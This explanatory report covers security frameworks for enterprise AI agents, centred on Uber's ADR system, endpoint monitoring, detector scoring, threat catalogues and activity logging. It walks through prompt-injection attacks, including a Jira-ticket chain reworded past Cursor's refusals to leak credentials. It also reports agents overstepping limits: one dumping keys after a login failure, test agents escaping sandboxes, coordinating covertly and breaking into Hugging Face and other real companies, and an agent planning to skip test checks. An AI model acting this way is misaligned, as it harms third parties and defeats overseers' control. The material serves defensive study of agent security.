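# Security frameworks for enterprise AI agents: observability, benchmarking and threat detection in production

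## What enterprise AI agents do and why ordinary security software misses their failures

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools such as a command line, a file editor or a connection to a company database. Companies now give agents to programmers and, increasingly, to staff in other departments. These agents read source code, query internal systems and change live services, usually with the permissions of the employee who started them. A security framework for enterprise agents is the set of programs and procedures a company uses to record this activity, test its defences, and detect and respond to dangerous behaviour.

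The best-documented framework is Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR), which the ride-hailing company Uber built to monitor its own agents. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's design and first ten months of use. Uber has since released much of the code.

### One session, step by step

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives a short example. A developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Claude Code sends this prompt to the model, along with standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model responds with a request to run the project's tests. Claude Code runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests the contents of two files, the program and its tests. Next, it requests an edit to the program and a second test run, in which all three tests pass. The model then sends a plain-text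 message with no further request, which ends the loop.

Each of these requests is a tool call, a structured message that names a function and supplies its arguments. The model produces the request, and the agent program around it runs the function, because the model cannot act on the developer's machine by itself.

Before calling a tool, the model often generates a passage of reasoning about its next step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model reasons about the task, then calls a tool named "shell" with a command that prints the README. Codex adds the reasoning, the call and the file's text to the prompt and queries the model again. It keeps the reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can open, so the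 developer's machine never has the full text in readable form.

Since every result goes into the next prompt, whatever an agent reads can change what it does next. This lets an agent recover from a failed test, but an attacker can also steer it by hiding instructions in a file or web page that it will read (indirect prompt injection).

A session is one run of an agent, from the first prompt to the last action. The example above took four passes through the loop, but a larger job can chain dozens of tool calls, and Bolin says hundreds are possible. Anthropic calls each pass a "turn", while OpenAI uses the word for everything between a user's message and the final answer. Turn counts from the two companies' products are therefore not comparable.

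According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run any command its user could run. Developers can require it to ask before each edit or command, but in recent versions interactive sessions start in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, so an action may run without anyone having looked at it first.

### Hosts, servers and two kinds of agent

Some tools are built into the agent, and others connect to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The agent application, such as Cursor or Claude Code, is the host, and the programs that offer tools are servers. Servers may run on the same computer or elsewhere. One server might search a task tracker, while another queries a database. In Bolin's example, the list of tools that Codex sends to the model includes a weather-forecast tool from an MCP server,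 described in the same format as Codex's own shell tool. Codex applies its sandbox (restrictions on file and network access) only to the shell tool, and MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the host keeps the full conversation and each server receives only the information it needs. This protects privacy but makes incidents harder to investigate. The operator of a database server can log that an agent requested a customer's record, but may have no way to learn what the user originally wanted. Outsiders also build many of the servers. Li and colleagues cite one public marketplace that listed more than 16,800 of them by 2025.

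Uber's *ADR* repository distinguishes employee-facing agents, such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, from customer-facing ones, such as support agents. The distinction matters for security because a coding agent takes instructions from an employee and can usually do whatever that employee can, whereas a customer-facing agent takes instructions from strangers. Builders of customer-facing agents therefore have more reason to decide in advance which tools the agents can use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP* describes how Uber's grocery assistant and customer-support agents run on a development kit in which a configuration file selects the servers and tools. Uber also has a no-code platform on which staff build internal agents for routine office work. Most of the public evidence about agent security in companies, however, concerns coding agents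 on employees' machines.

### How quickly the activity grew at Uber

Uber's first session was on 15 December 2024, according to the slides for Hu, Li and colleagues' (2026) conference talk on ADR. Uber reached 100 sessions a day on 10 April 2025 and 10,000 a day on 28 October 2025. For 2026, the slides list more than 200,000 a day across about 30,000 endpoints (Macs and Linux development machines).

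That last figure is less certain than the earlier ones. In August 2026, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, spoke of more than 50,000 sessions a day, according to State of AI's *Uber Open-Sources The Security System It Built* (2026). Neither source explains how it counted. Automation may account for part of the gap. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) notes that a growing share of sessions begin without a human, when automated agents review code, repair failed builds or sort through alerts, and a count that includes those sessions would be higher than one that excludes them. The Agentic AI Foundation's figure of 60,000 executions a week must come from an even narrower count.

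People could not review every session, even at the lower figure of 50,000 a day. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need more than 800 hours to review one day's activity. Medisetty reports that the number of weekly agent users at Uber rose sevenfold between February and August 2026, and that Uber attributes more than 70% of its pull requests (proposed code changes) to agents.

### What endpoint software records, and what it lacks

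Companies already monitor employees' computers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which tracks processes, files and network connections and raises an alert when it finds a suspicious pattern. The alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews them and handles incidents. CrowdStrike, a large EDR vendor, says its sensor captures the commands, scripts, file activity and network connections of every application on a machine, including AI agents.

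This works well when the act alone is enough to reveal an attacker. An unknown program that reads stored passwords is a problem whatever the reason. With an agent, the same act can be right or wrong depending on the request that led to it.

Suppose EDR logs a process under Claude Code reading a developer's private SSH key, which lets its holder log in to company servers, and then opening a web connection. If the developer had asked the agent to find out why logins to a build server were failing, reading the key is a reasonable step, and the web connection may be a search for the error message. But suppose the developer had typed "summarize this Jira ticket", the example Li and colleagues use. Summarising a ticket in Jira, a task tracker, doesn't require a private key, so the agent has probably picked up an instruction from somewhere else. The file, program and user account are the same in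 both sessions. An analyst could tell the sessions apart at once from the prompt and the agent's reasoning, but conventional EDR collects neither.

In a July 2026 case, the security company Elastic examined a Mac on which shells running under Claude Code had sent a username and password to a temporary public web address and downloaded spending figures from an application there. The session also opened a tunnel that made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed LaunchAgents, a macOS mechanism that restarts programs automatically, to keep the tunnel open. This activity is equally consistent with an intruder setting up lasting access and with a developer who wanted to check a home-made dashboard from elsewhere and let the agent set it up. Elastic worked from process, file and network events and did not determine which explanation was correct. The developer's prompts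 would probably have settled the question quickly. Elastic advised keeping such alerts prominent and recording both explanations.

Ordinary agent use also creates a lot of noise in Elastic's alerts. One rule tracks every process that an AI tool starts. It fires on routine commands that check the state of a code project and on a command that prints Claude Code's own login token from the Mac's password store. Printing the token looks like theft, but it is documented behaviour of the product.

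A security alert can be justified even when there is no attacker. Hu and colleagues describe an agent at Uber that could not log in because a certificate had expired. The agent should have asked the user to sign in again. Instead, it dumped credentials, found SSH keys and explored other development machines, setting off EDR alerts. The alerts were accurate, but they could not show that the behaviour had started with a simple request from an employee. An analyst who saw only the alerts would reasonably have begun to hunt for an intruder.

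EDR can still stop some harmful agent actions. In another case Elastic reviewed, a Cursor session tried to extract decrypted passwords from a Mac's keychain, and endpoint controls blocked the attempt. EDR also does not depend on the agent's own logs, which may be incomplete.

The gap has also narrowed during 2026. In June, Shteinberg (2026) wrote in *The next frontier in endpoint security* that local agents run as ordinary processes and leave SOC teams with little context, and announced an extension of Microsoft Defender to address this. The preview version inspects the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool's response, but not the model's reasoning. Microsoft lists only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI as supported agents. In September, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Guardian, which, according to SC Media, links activity on the machine to the user's prompt and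 the tools involved. The complaint that EDR cannot see prompts is therefore still true of conventional EDR and of agents that the new products do not yet cover, but no longer of every product on the market.

### How to score a detector

Even with access to prompts, a detector can raise an alert on a harmless session or miss a hostile one. Three rates measure these mistakes. In a sample of ten sessions, five hostile and five harmless, a detector might raise four alerts, three on hostile sessions and one on a harmless session.

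- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are correct. Here it is 3 out of 4, or 75%.
- **Recall** is the share of real attacks that raise an alert: 3 out of 5, or 60%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of harmless sessions that raise an alert: 1 out of 5, or 20%.

Precision and recall divide by different totals and are easy to mix up. Uber has a filter that checks prompts for passwords and other secrets before they leave the laptop. Li and colleagues report that it flagged 212 different credentials, of which 206 were real, for a precision of 97.2%. A news article about the release, *It's 11 PM; do you know what your agents are up to?*, misreported this as the software blocking 97.2% of the secrets about to be copied out. That would be recall, which the paper does not give for this filter and which can't be calculated without knowing how many secrets the filter missed.

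A detector can also do well on one rate and poorly on another. On Uber's own benchmark, ADR caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no alerts on 260 harmless tasks, so its precision was 100% but its recall only 67%. On AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, it caught all 38 attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of 55 harmless tasks, for 100% recall, 93% precision and a 5.5% false-positive rate. Li and colleagues ran these tests with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both long superseded, so the scores are a poor guide to what a detector could achieve now.

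### The four jobs of a security framework

Uber divides its system into observing, evaluating, detecting and preventing. Most agent security frameworks can be divided the same way if prevention includes what a company does after an alert. Plainer names for the four parts are recording, testing, detection and response. Recording turns the prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results that agents produce into an ordered account of each session. Testing runs staged attacks and harmless tasks against a defence to produce measurements such as precision and recall. Detection uses the session records to produce alerts for the SOC. Response is the decision, made after an alert or before a tool call runs, to allow the action, block it, cut off the agent's access or open an investigation.

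## What goes wrong with deployed agents: attacks, mistakes and recorded incidents

Agents cause harm in three main ways. An outsider may manipulate the agent through something it reads. Someone may tamper with a component the agent depends on, such as a tool server or a software package. Or the agent may misread a request, or go further than its user wanted, without any attack. All three can leak a company password to an outside server, but they call for different responses. If a hostile support ticket caused the leak, the company has to find the ticket and every agent that read it, but if the agent made a mistake, there is no attacker to look for.

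### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material that an agent reads. It works because the model receives that material in the same prompt as the user's request. Developers can label the parts of the prompt, and model companies train their models to ignore instructions that arrive inside data, but nothing in a language model's design enforces the separation. An attacker can therefore do this without an account at the victim's company, as long as they can put text where the agent will read it.

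Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* demonstrates the attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Marina Simakov published the findings on 1 August 2025, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025). The chain has four steps:

1. The attacker emails a company's support address. The customer-service system turns the email into a ticket, and an automatic sync copies the ticket into the developers' Jira.
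2. A developer asks Cursor to deal with the ticket. Cursor fetches it through an MCP server for Jira, and the attacker's text enters the prompt.
3. The text presents itself as part of a fault report and asks the agent to look for certain strings on the developer's machine. The strings are credentials.
4. The agent sends out what it finds, either in a comment on the ticket, which the sync may carry back to the attacker, or inside the address of a web page on the attacker's server.

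Someone had a good reason to switch on each connection in this chain. Cursor refused Simakov's first ticket, and its reasoning included a note that it should not search for secrets. A reworded ticket that didn't mention secrets got Cursor to extract an access token from the code repository. The second test targeted dummy Amazon cloud credentials stored elsewhere on the machine. Cursor rejected several attempts before one worked, and it read the credentials file even though a setting called External-File Protection was on. Simakov had turned off automatic running for this test, so Cursor prepared the outgoing request and waited for approval. Many developers leave automatic running on because approving every tool call is tiring. Cursor's makers replied that this was a known issue and advised users to vet the servers they connect.

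Li and colleagues later emulated the chain at Uber, and ADR flagged the injection, the credential access and the outgoing transfer.

Simakov's test shows that the attack is possible, but not how many agents in ordinary use are vulnerable to it. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports a larger test in 2026, in which the security firm Tenet used fake bug reports to reach coding agents through Sentry, a service that collects software errors. Agents at more than 100 organisations, including one of the largest American technology companies, ran Tenet's harmless test code. Sentry responded by filtering the specific text Tenet had used. Tenet considers a broader fix difficult because agents treat the output of their tools as instructions.

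### Compromised tools, packages and skills

An attacker who controls a component that an agent uses can rely less on persuading the agent. Agents install software packages, connect to MCP servers and load skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. Package installers often run code from the package, so a malicious package can take effect as soon as the agent installs it. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, uses this method regularly. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how the team builds a malicious library and then asks an agent to install it. Coding agents install libraries all the time, so neither the agent nor a second model that reviews its commands is likely to block the installation.

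Tool servers also allow other attacks. In a "tool rug pull", a tool changes its behaviour after the user has approved it, so a review at installation does not detect the problem. In "tool shadowing", a malicious tool takes the place of a trusted one, so the agent calls the wrong tool while appearing to work correctly.

In their conference slides, Li and colleagues describe supply-chain attacks at Uber as "not rare" and increasing. They mention the Shai-Hulud campaign, which spread through JavaScript packages, and a compromise of the JavaScript package Axios. Both could affect any person or agent that installed the software. Uber also found a problem more specific to agents. Some skills collected unnecessary information from developers' machines. Li and colleagues do not say whether the people who wrote those skills were malicious or careless. The company's exposure is the same either way,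 and a scan that looks only for known malware would probably miss such skills.

### Mistakes and overreach

Some of Uber's cases involve no attacker. One user asked an agent to delete a folder named "A" and its subfolders, and the agent also deleted a folder named "A B". Another asked for a cleanup and lost all the files. Agents run such commands under the employee's identity, so the company's systems treat them as legitimate. The safety checks that vendors build into agents detect well-known destructive commands, such as the Unix command that deletes a whole directory tree, but they don't cover Uber's internal tools.

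Agents can also leak data by accident. According to Li and colleagues, agents at Uber have written software that streams data out of the company, bypassing the programs meant to catch outgoing sensitive files. The agents could not tell which data was sensitive.

Similar problems have occurred outside Uber. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites an agent that had remote access to its user's computer and made unintended changes that left the machine unusable. The paper argues that investigators need an agent's written reasoning to establish what caused an incident, and cites an OpenAI agent whose reasoning showed that it planned to cheat on a test by skipping the checks on its code.

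An agent that deletes the wrong folder has misunderstood its task. The agent described earlier understood its task well enough, but when an expired certificate blocked it, it went looking for other people's keys instead of stopping. The most serious agent incident that OpenAI has disclosed also began with an agent that did not stop when it was blocked.

### Test agents that reached real companies

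In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. They ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products, because the aim was to measure what the models could do. Their sandboxes were supposed to have no internet access, but could reach an internal software package server that was connected to the internet.

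The trouble had started in May, during training, when an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. By the end of the month, some had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

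A week later the agents' activity brought the server down, and OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Within two days, agents had set up a new message board and found another way onto the internet. Between 10 and 13 July they used Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed online, and previously unknown flaws, to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model had carried it out, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

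The agents were looking for answers to their test. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had their flags, but they had read the test's public code and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

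In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. This resembles indirect prompt injection, except that no person wrote the instructions.

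OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. The prompts described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the environment.

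In the first case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four separate runs, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. For the victims, this was a supply-chain attack carried out by an agent. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

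Anthropic sees these cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair where Claude had good reason to believe the false prompt, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it had worked out the truth.

Further cases came out in August. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also broken into a real website from Irregular's test environment, again because a fictional target shared its name with a real domain. It also reported two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately provided internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests. Monitoring there detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about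 an hour.

All these agents were running with reduced safeguards on tasks that told them to break into something, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often an office coding agent will attack a third party. The detection failures are more relevant to an ordinary company. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. OpenAI's responders got an alert and correctly identified its source, but did not foresee what the behaviour would lead to.

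### What the threat lists count

Security teams use shared lists of threats to decide what to test for and how to label what they find. Li and colleagues compiled one for ADR from public frameworks, incident reports, Uber's own telemetry and conversations with red-team experts. It has 17 techniques, grouped under five tactics that describe the attacker's aim:

- gaining access and running malicious actions (six techniques, including indirect prompt injection)
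- abusing permissions (two)
- getting around security controls (three)
- corrupting the agent's data or reasoning (four)
- exhausting computing resources (two)

The list covers tool servers in detail, with separate entries for rug pulls, shadowing and connections to unvetted servers. But it leaves out plain mistakes, since it defines almost every tactic as something an adversary does. It has no entry for the deleted folders, even though the same team's slides include "hallucination" and "excessive agency" among the main risks at Uber.

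The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has published a list of ten risks for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Seven overlap with ADR's list to varying degrees: hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, compromised supply chains, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and insecure messages between agents. The other three have no direct counterpart there. "Cascading failures" are false signals that spread through automated systems and do more damage at each stage. "Human-agent trust exploitation" happens when people approve a harmful action because the agent's explanation sounds convincing. "Rogue agents" conceal what they do or act on their own initiative, and the Hugging Face intrusion would fit this category. However, OWASP's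 agent list has no separate entry for exhausted resources, which OWASP covers in a separate list for applications built on language models.

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a much larger catalogue called ATLAS, modelled on its widely used catalogue of conventional hacking techniques. Version 5.1.0, from November 2025, had 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. The latest version Vectra AI describes, 5.4.0 from February 2026, added more techniques aimed at agents. ATLAS also covers machine-learning pipelines, the systems that companies use to build and train models, according to Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). The other two lists contain little about those pipelines. Like ADR's list, though, ATLAS covers what adversaries do.

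ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, which neither of the other lists does. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. By these definitions, Simakov's attack on Cursor counts as demonstrated. The grades help a security team with limited time to put techniques that criminals already use ahead of those that have worked only in research.

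The lists can also classify the same event differently. In 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs showed that an agent connected to the code-hosting site GitHub could leak private code. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite this as a supply-chain vulnerability, while Li and colleagues put it under excessive tool permissions. If two companies use different lists, their figures for "supply-chain incidents" are therefore not comparable without checking the individual cases.

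None of the three has an obvious heading for an employee who pastes a working password into a prompt.

### Why Uber rarely sees prompt injection

That omission matters because exposed credentials are the problem Uber sees most often. ADR found hundreds of serious exposures, across 26 categories, in which passwords, keys or similar secrets had gone to AI vendors, model providers or MCP servers. Li and colleagues describe the sharing as inadvertent. They found prompt injection "surprisingly rare" and conclude in their slides that it needs no action at present.

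Other specialists see it very differently. In August 2026 OWASP published a new edition of its Top 10 for applications built on language models, again with prompt injection in first place. OWASP also has a list for agents, in which it ranks goal hijacking first. NVIDIA's red team, after six months of testing agents, reports that prompt-based defences are "routinely subverted".

These claims conflict less than they appear to, because Uber describes what turned up in daily use, while NVIDIA describes what happens when skilled people try to break an agent. An attack can be easy and still be rare if few people attempt it. OWASP's ranking is mostly expert opinion. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote among practitioners carried three quarters of the weight and incident data one quarter. The data covered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639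 had enough detail to classify.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident data alone. Disclosure of sensitive information, which includes credentials that users enter by accident, came second, and the vote and the data agreed on it. Misinformation, meaning wrong output that someone or something then acts on, was near the top of the incident record but near the bottom of the vote. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the record agree most clearly. OWASP's incident data are therefore much like Uber's experience, whereas the voters ranked the risks differently.

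According to OWASP, few successful prompt injection attacks reach a public database because companies work so hard to prevent them. This may be true, but the count would be just as low if attackers rarely tried. The number of blocked attempts would help show which explanation is right, but vulnerability databases don't record it. They also mainly describe flaws in products, so an attack that worked once against a company's in-house agent may never appear in them.

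The voters may also have been influenced by published research, which focuses far more on attacks against agents' inputs than on agents' actions. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt mainly with input attacks, such as prompt injection, and only four papers (4.7%) dealt mainly with what the agent does, such as misusing a tool or escaping a sandbox.

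The type of agent explains much of the remaining difference. Most of the agents that NVIDIA tested were connected to a chat service. Several held individual users' credentials and would answer anyone authorised on the internal network. The testers often just told the agent that they were administrators or were debugging it. This is direct manipulation by the user, and a coding agent's user is normally an employee with no reason to attempt it. Li and colleagues accept that public-facing agents can be tricked, although they consider those agents' actions easy to track. But the type of agent can't explain all of the difference, because Simakov and Tenet both reached coding agents, through a ticket and a bug report.

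Another reason, according to Li and colleagues, is that model companies have invested heavily in resistance to injection. NVIDIA's team agrees that the most advanced models are harder to manipulate, but adds that someone with enough time and expertise can still manipulate nearly all of them. Simakov similarly succeeded after several refusals. Tenet's test shows that agents in ordinary use in 2026 could still act on planted text. It does not give a success rate, which would require counting the agents that read the text and ignored it. Some of the agents that ran harmless code might also have refused something openly malicious. Better models have probably stopped many crude attacks, which would reduce the number of incidents at a company like Uber but would not protect it from a patient attacker.

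Uber may also have more injections than it knows about, since its finding depends on what ADR records and flags. Secrets are comparatively easy to find because many have a recognisable format, while a good injection looks like normal work. If a ticket tricks an agent into leaking a key, an analyst may also file the case as credential exposure and never trace it back to the ticket. ADR's benchmark scores don't settle whether Uber is missing injections, since ADR caught every injection in AgentDojo but missed a third of the attacks in Uber's broader test.

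ADR also relies on agents' own logs, which are incomplete. The security company Sysdig has observed about seven operating-system processes for every action an agent logs, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. Sysdig published this figure while launching a product that monitors those processes. The ratio is not evidence of hidden attacks, because one innocent command can start several processes. The intrusions that Anthropic disclosed are a better reason for caution, because they show that organisations can be broken into without noticing.

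Uber's finding is probably right about its own staff's everyday use of coding agents, and it supports dealing with exposed credentials first. But it is a weak reason to ignore injection, particularly where an agent holds credentials and reads text that outsiders can write. A company could test its own exposure by planting harmless instructions in its tickets and documents, then counting how many agents follow them and how many of those sessions raise an alert.

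## Recording agent activity: local logs, gateways, hooks and the operating system

A company can only record agents that it knows about, and its existing registers of devices and software are of limited help in finding them. Sullivan's *agent discovery* gives the example of a register that correctly lists Cursor on a laptop. A configuration file on that laptop may connect Cursor to an MCP server for GitHub, using the developer's personal access token. The register does not show this connection, which largely determines what the agent can do.

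### Finding the agents

Uber's tool for this is ADR Discovery, which it added to the public repository in late August 2026, a few weeks after the first release. According to Li and colleagues, the tool searches an employee's computer for AI applications, command-line agents, code editor extensions, programs that run models locally, and MCP servers. It flags anything it does not recognise for a person to review.

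SafeDep documents a similar command, *vet ai discover*, which can search the whole machine or a single project. Such scanners tend to detect each product separately. The code documentation for one of them, on pkg.go.dev, shows a separate reader for each application, such as Claude Code or Cursor, plus checks for editor extensions and command-line programs. A scanner built this way finds only the products its developers thought of, so the review of unknown items is important when new agents appear every month.

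An inventory scan also lets the security team check whether staff follow the company's rules on agents. For example, Uber has blocked OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can install third-party skills, and Li and colleagues report that every new agent needs a security review before staff can use it.

Scanning laptops does not find agents that run in a vendor's cloud, though some commercial products try to cover these too. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents* (2026) describes an inventory that includes agents built in Salesforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and lists each agent's permissions and the employees responsible for it. Any inventory goes out of date quickly because, as Help Net Security notes, agents can gain skills and connections in the middle of a task. A company therefore also needs a record of what each agent does,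 which it can collect in four places: the agent's own files, the network path to its models and tools, the agent program's loop, and the operating system underneath.

### Local logs

Coding agents save their conversations in files on the user's machine so that the user can resume them later. The ADR Sensor reads these files. Cursor keeps its history in SQLite, a database held in a single file, while Claude Code and Codex write JSONL, a text format with one structured record per line. The Sensor has a parser for each product that finds the files, links the scattered entries from each session, and converts them to a common format.

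Uber's *ADR Sensor* includes a sample of the resulting record. It lists the computer, the user, the model and the project folder, followed by the messages in order. In the sample, a user asks for help with a bug, and the agent replies that it will look at the code. That reply has a tool call attached, with the file the agent asked for, the text that came back and a note that the call succeeded. A reviewer can follow the session from request to result without opening the original files.

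The Sensor also collects the settings of MCP servers, the Python and JavaScript packages on the machine, the agent's skills, and the project files that give it standing instructions. These help explain behaviour that the conversation alone would not, such as when an agent does something its user never asked for, which may be caused by a line in a project file.

The Sensor runs once an hour and takes 0.182 seconds on average, according to Li and colleagues, which adds up to less than five seconds a day on each machine. It requires no change to the agent and can recover sessions from before anyone installed it. By default it reads the last two weeks of sessions, but it can also read everything still on the disk. For Claude Code that usually means 30 days, because the program deletes older transcripts.

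According to Anthropic, Claude Code's transcript records anything that passes through a tool, including file contents, command output and pasted text. But it covers only what passes between the model and its tools. If the agent runs a script, the transcript contains the command and whatever the script printed. It doesn't record which files the script opened or which servers it contacted, unless the script printed them.

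The hourly schedule is another limitation, because a session that begins just after one run can finish long before the next. Local logs are therefore better for investigating sessions afterwards than for stopping them. The parsers also need constant upkeep, because vendors can change their log formats in any update. Li and colleagues say that new tools with different formats kept arriving at Uber. The company's internal version covers at least seven coding tools on macOS, Linux and Windows, whereas version 1.0.0 of the public package lists six, none of them on Windows.

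When a format changes, a parser may return nothing, which looks the same as an employee not using the agent that day. Comparing session counts with the inventory would catch some of these failures. If forty machines have Cursor and all forty show no sessions on the day of an update, the parser is the likely cause.

### Gateways

A gateway is a server that agent traffic must pass through. A model gateway sits between the agent and the language model, and an MCP gateway sits between the agent and its tool servers. Both record activity as it happens, away from the employee's machine.

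Li and colleagues decided against relying on gateways for ADR, although they accept that a gateway is easier to implement than the Sensor. They raise three objections. Agent applications need changes before they will send their traffic through a gateway. Gateways are incompatible with streaming, in which the model sends its answer piece by piece while generating it. And a gateway captures only part of the context, omitting, for example, the list of packages on the machine. To make a gateway the main source of data for detection, they suggest that agent applications attach the user's prompt and the agent's reasoning to each tool call, perhaps in a new "Context/Intent" field in the MCP standard.

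The objection that gateways lack context is strong for an MCP gateway, which receives a request to fetch a ticket or query a database, usually without the conversation that led to it. The objection is weaker for a model gateway, because the agent sends the model the conversation so far, including the results of earlier tool calls. The missing context there is mostly the state of the machine.

Streaming seems to be more of a problem for blocking answers than for recording them. A gateway that must approve a whole answer has to hold back the early pieces until the last one arrives, which defeats the purpose of streaming. If it only records answers, it can pass each piece on as it arrives and assemble the copy afterwards. At least one research system, AgentSight, reassembles streamed model traffic this way, although it captures the traffic on the machine rather than at a gateway.

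Uber itself runs an MCP gateway, which another team built for other reasons. The company has more than 10,000 internal services, and each team that built an agent used to write its own connections to them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, this meant Uber could not see which services agents called or what data they accessed. The gateway now turns the services' interface definitions into MCP tools. A language model writes the descriptions, and the owner of each service decides which tools to expose. The gateway also removes personal information from results, blocks write operations to critical services and logs the calls it lets through.

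A gateway is a good place to control and record access to shared company services. For a customer-support agent that works entirely through approved remote tools, it may capture nearly every action. But coding agents do much of their work on the laptop where they run, reading local files, running shell commands and using local MCP servers, and none of that passes through an MCP gateway. At Uber, for example, developers can add both local and remote MCP servers to Claude Code and Cursor. An agent that connects directly to an outside service also bypasses the gateway, unless the company blocks direct connections.

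### Hooks as recorders

Hooks can simply record events, although companies mostly discuss them as a way to block actions. Claude Code runs hooks when a session starts and ends, when the user submits a prompt, before and after tool calls, and when the agent stops. Each time, it passes a structured description of the event to a script or, according to Anthropic, sends it to a web address. A company can use this to copy each prompt to its own server before the agent processes it.

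The description includes the session's identifier, the working folder and, for a tool call, the arguments. An Anthropic reference from October 2025 shows that it also includes the permission mode. In one mode, "bypassPermissions", the agent acts without asking for approval. Li and colleagues found that many people at Uber consistently work in such a mode without a sandbox. Knowing the mode helps an investigator tell whether a person approved a command, which can otherwise be hard.

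Hooks therefore provide much of what the local log contains, without the wait. The information they provide about the agent's reasoning varies by product. Li and colleagues describe hooks that can run during reasoning steps, while Claude Code's hooks are tied to sessions, turns and tool calls. Claude Code also gives each hook the location of the session's transcript, so a script can read the rest of the conversation, but it then relies on the local log again.

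The overhead of hooks grows with the number of tool calls, because each hook script runs as a separate process. Tasks in Uber's benchmark average 28.5 tool calls, so a recorder that runs before and after every call would start an average of 57 processes per task. If the agent waits for each hook script to finish, a slow one will annoy developers, who will then look for ways to turn it off. Like local logs, hooks record that the agent started a script but not what the script then did.

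### Tracing in the operating system

A script needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and connect to the network. On Linux, eBPF lets administrators load small programs into the kernel that run whenever one of these events occurs. Before loading a program, the kernel checks that it will finish and will not access memory it shouldn't.

Operating-system tracing alone produces the same kind of record as endpoint detection and response (EDR). It accurately shows what the agent did, but not the request behind those actions. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also captures the agent's conversation with its model. That conversation is encrypted in transit, so AgentSight attaches to the functions on the agent's machine that encrypt outgoing messages and decrypt incoming ones, and copies the readable text.

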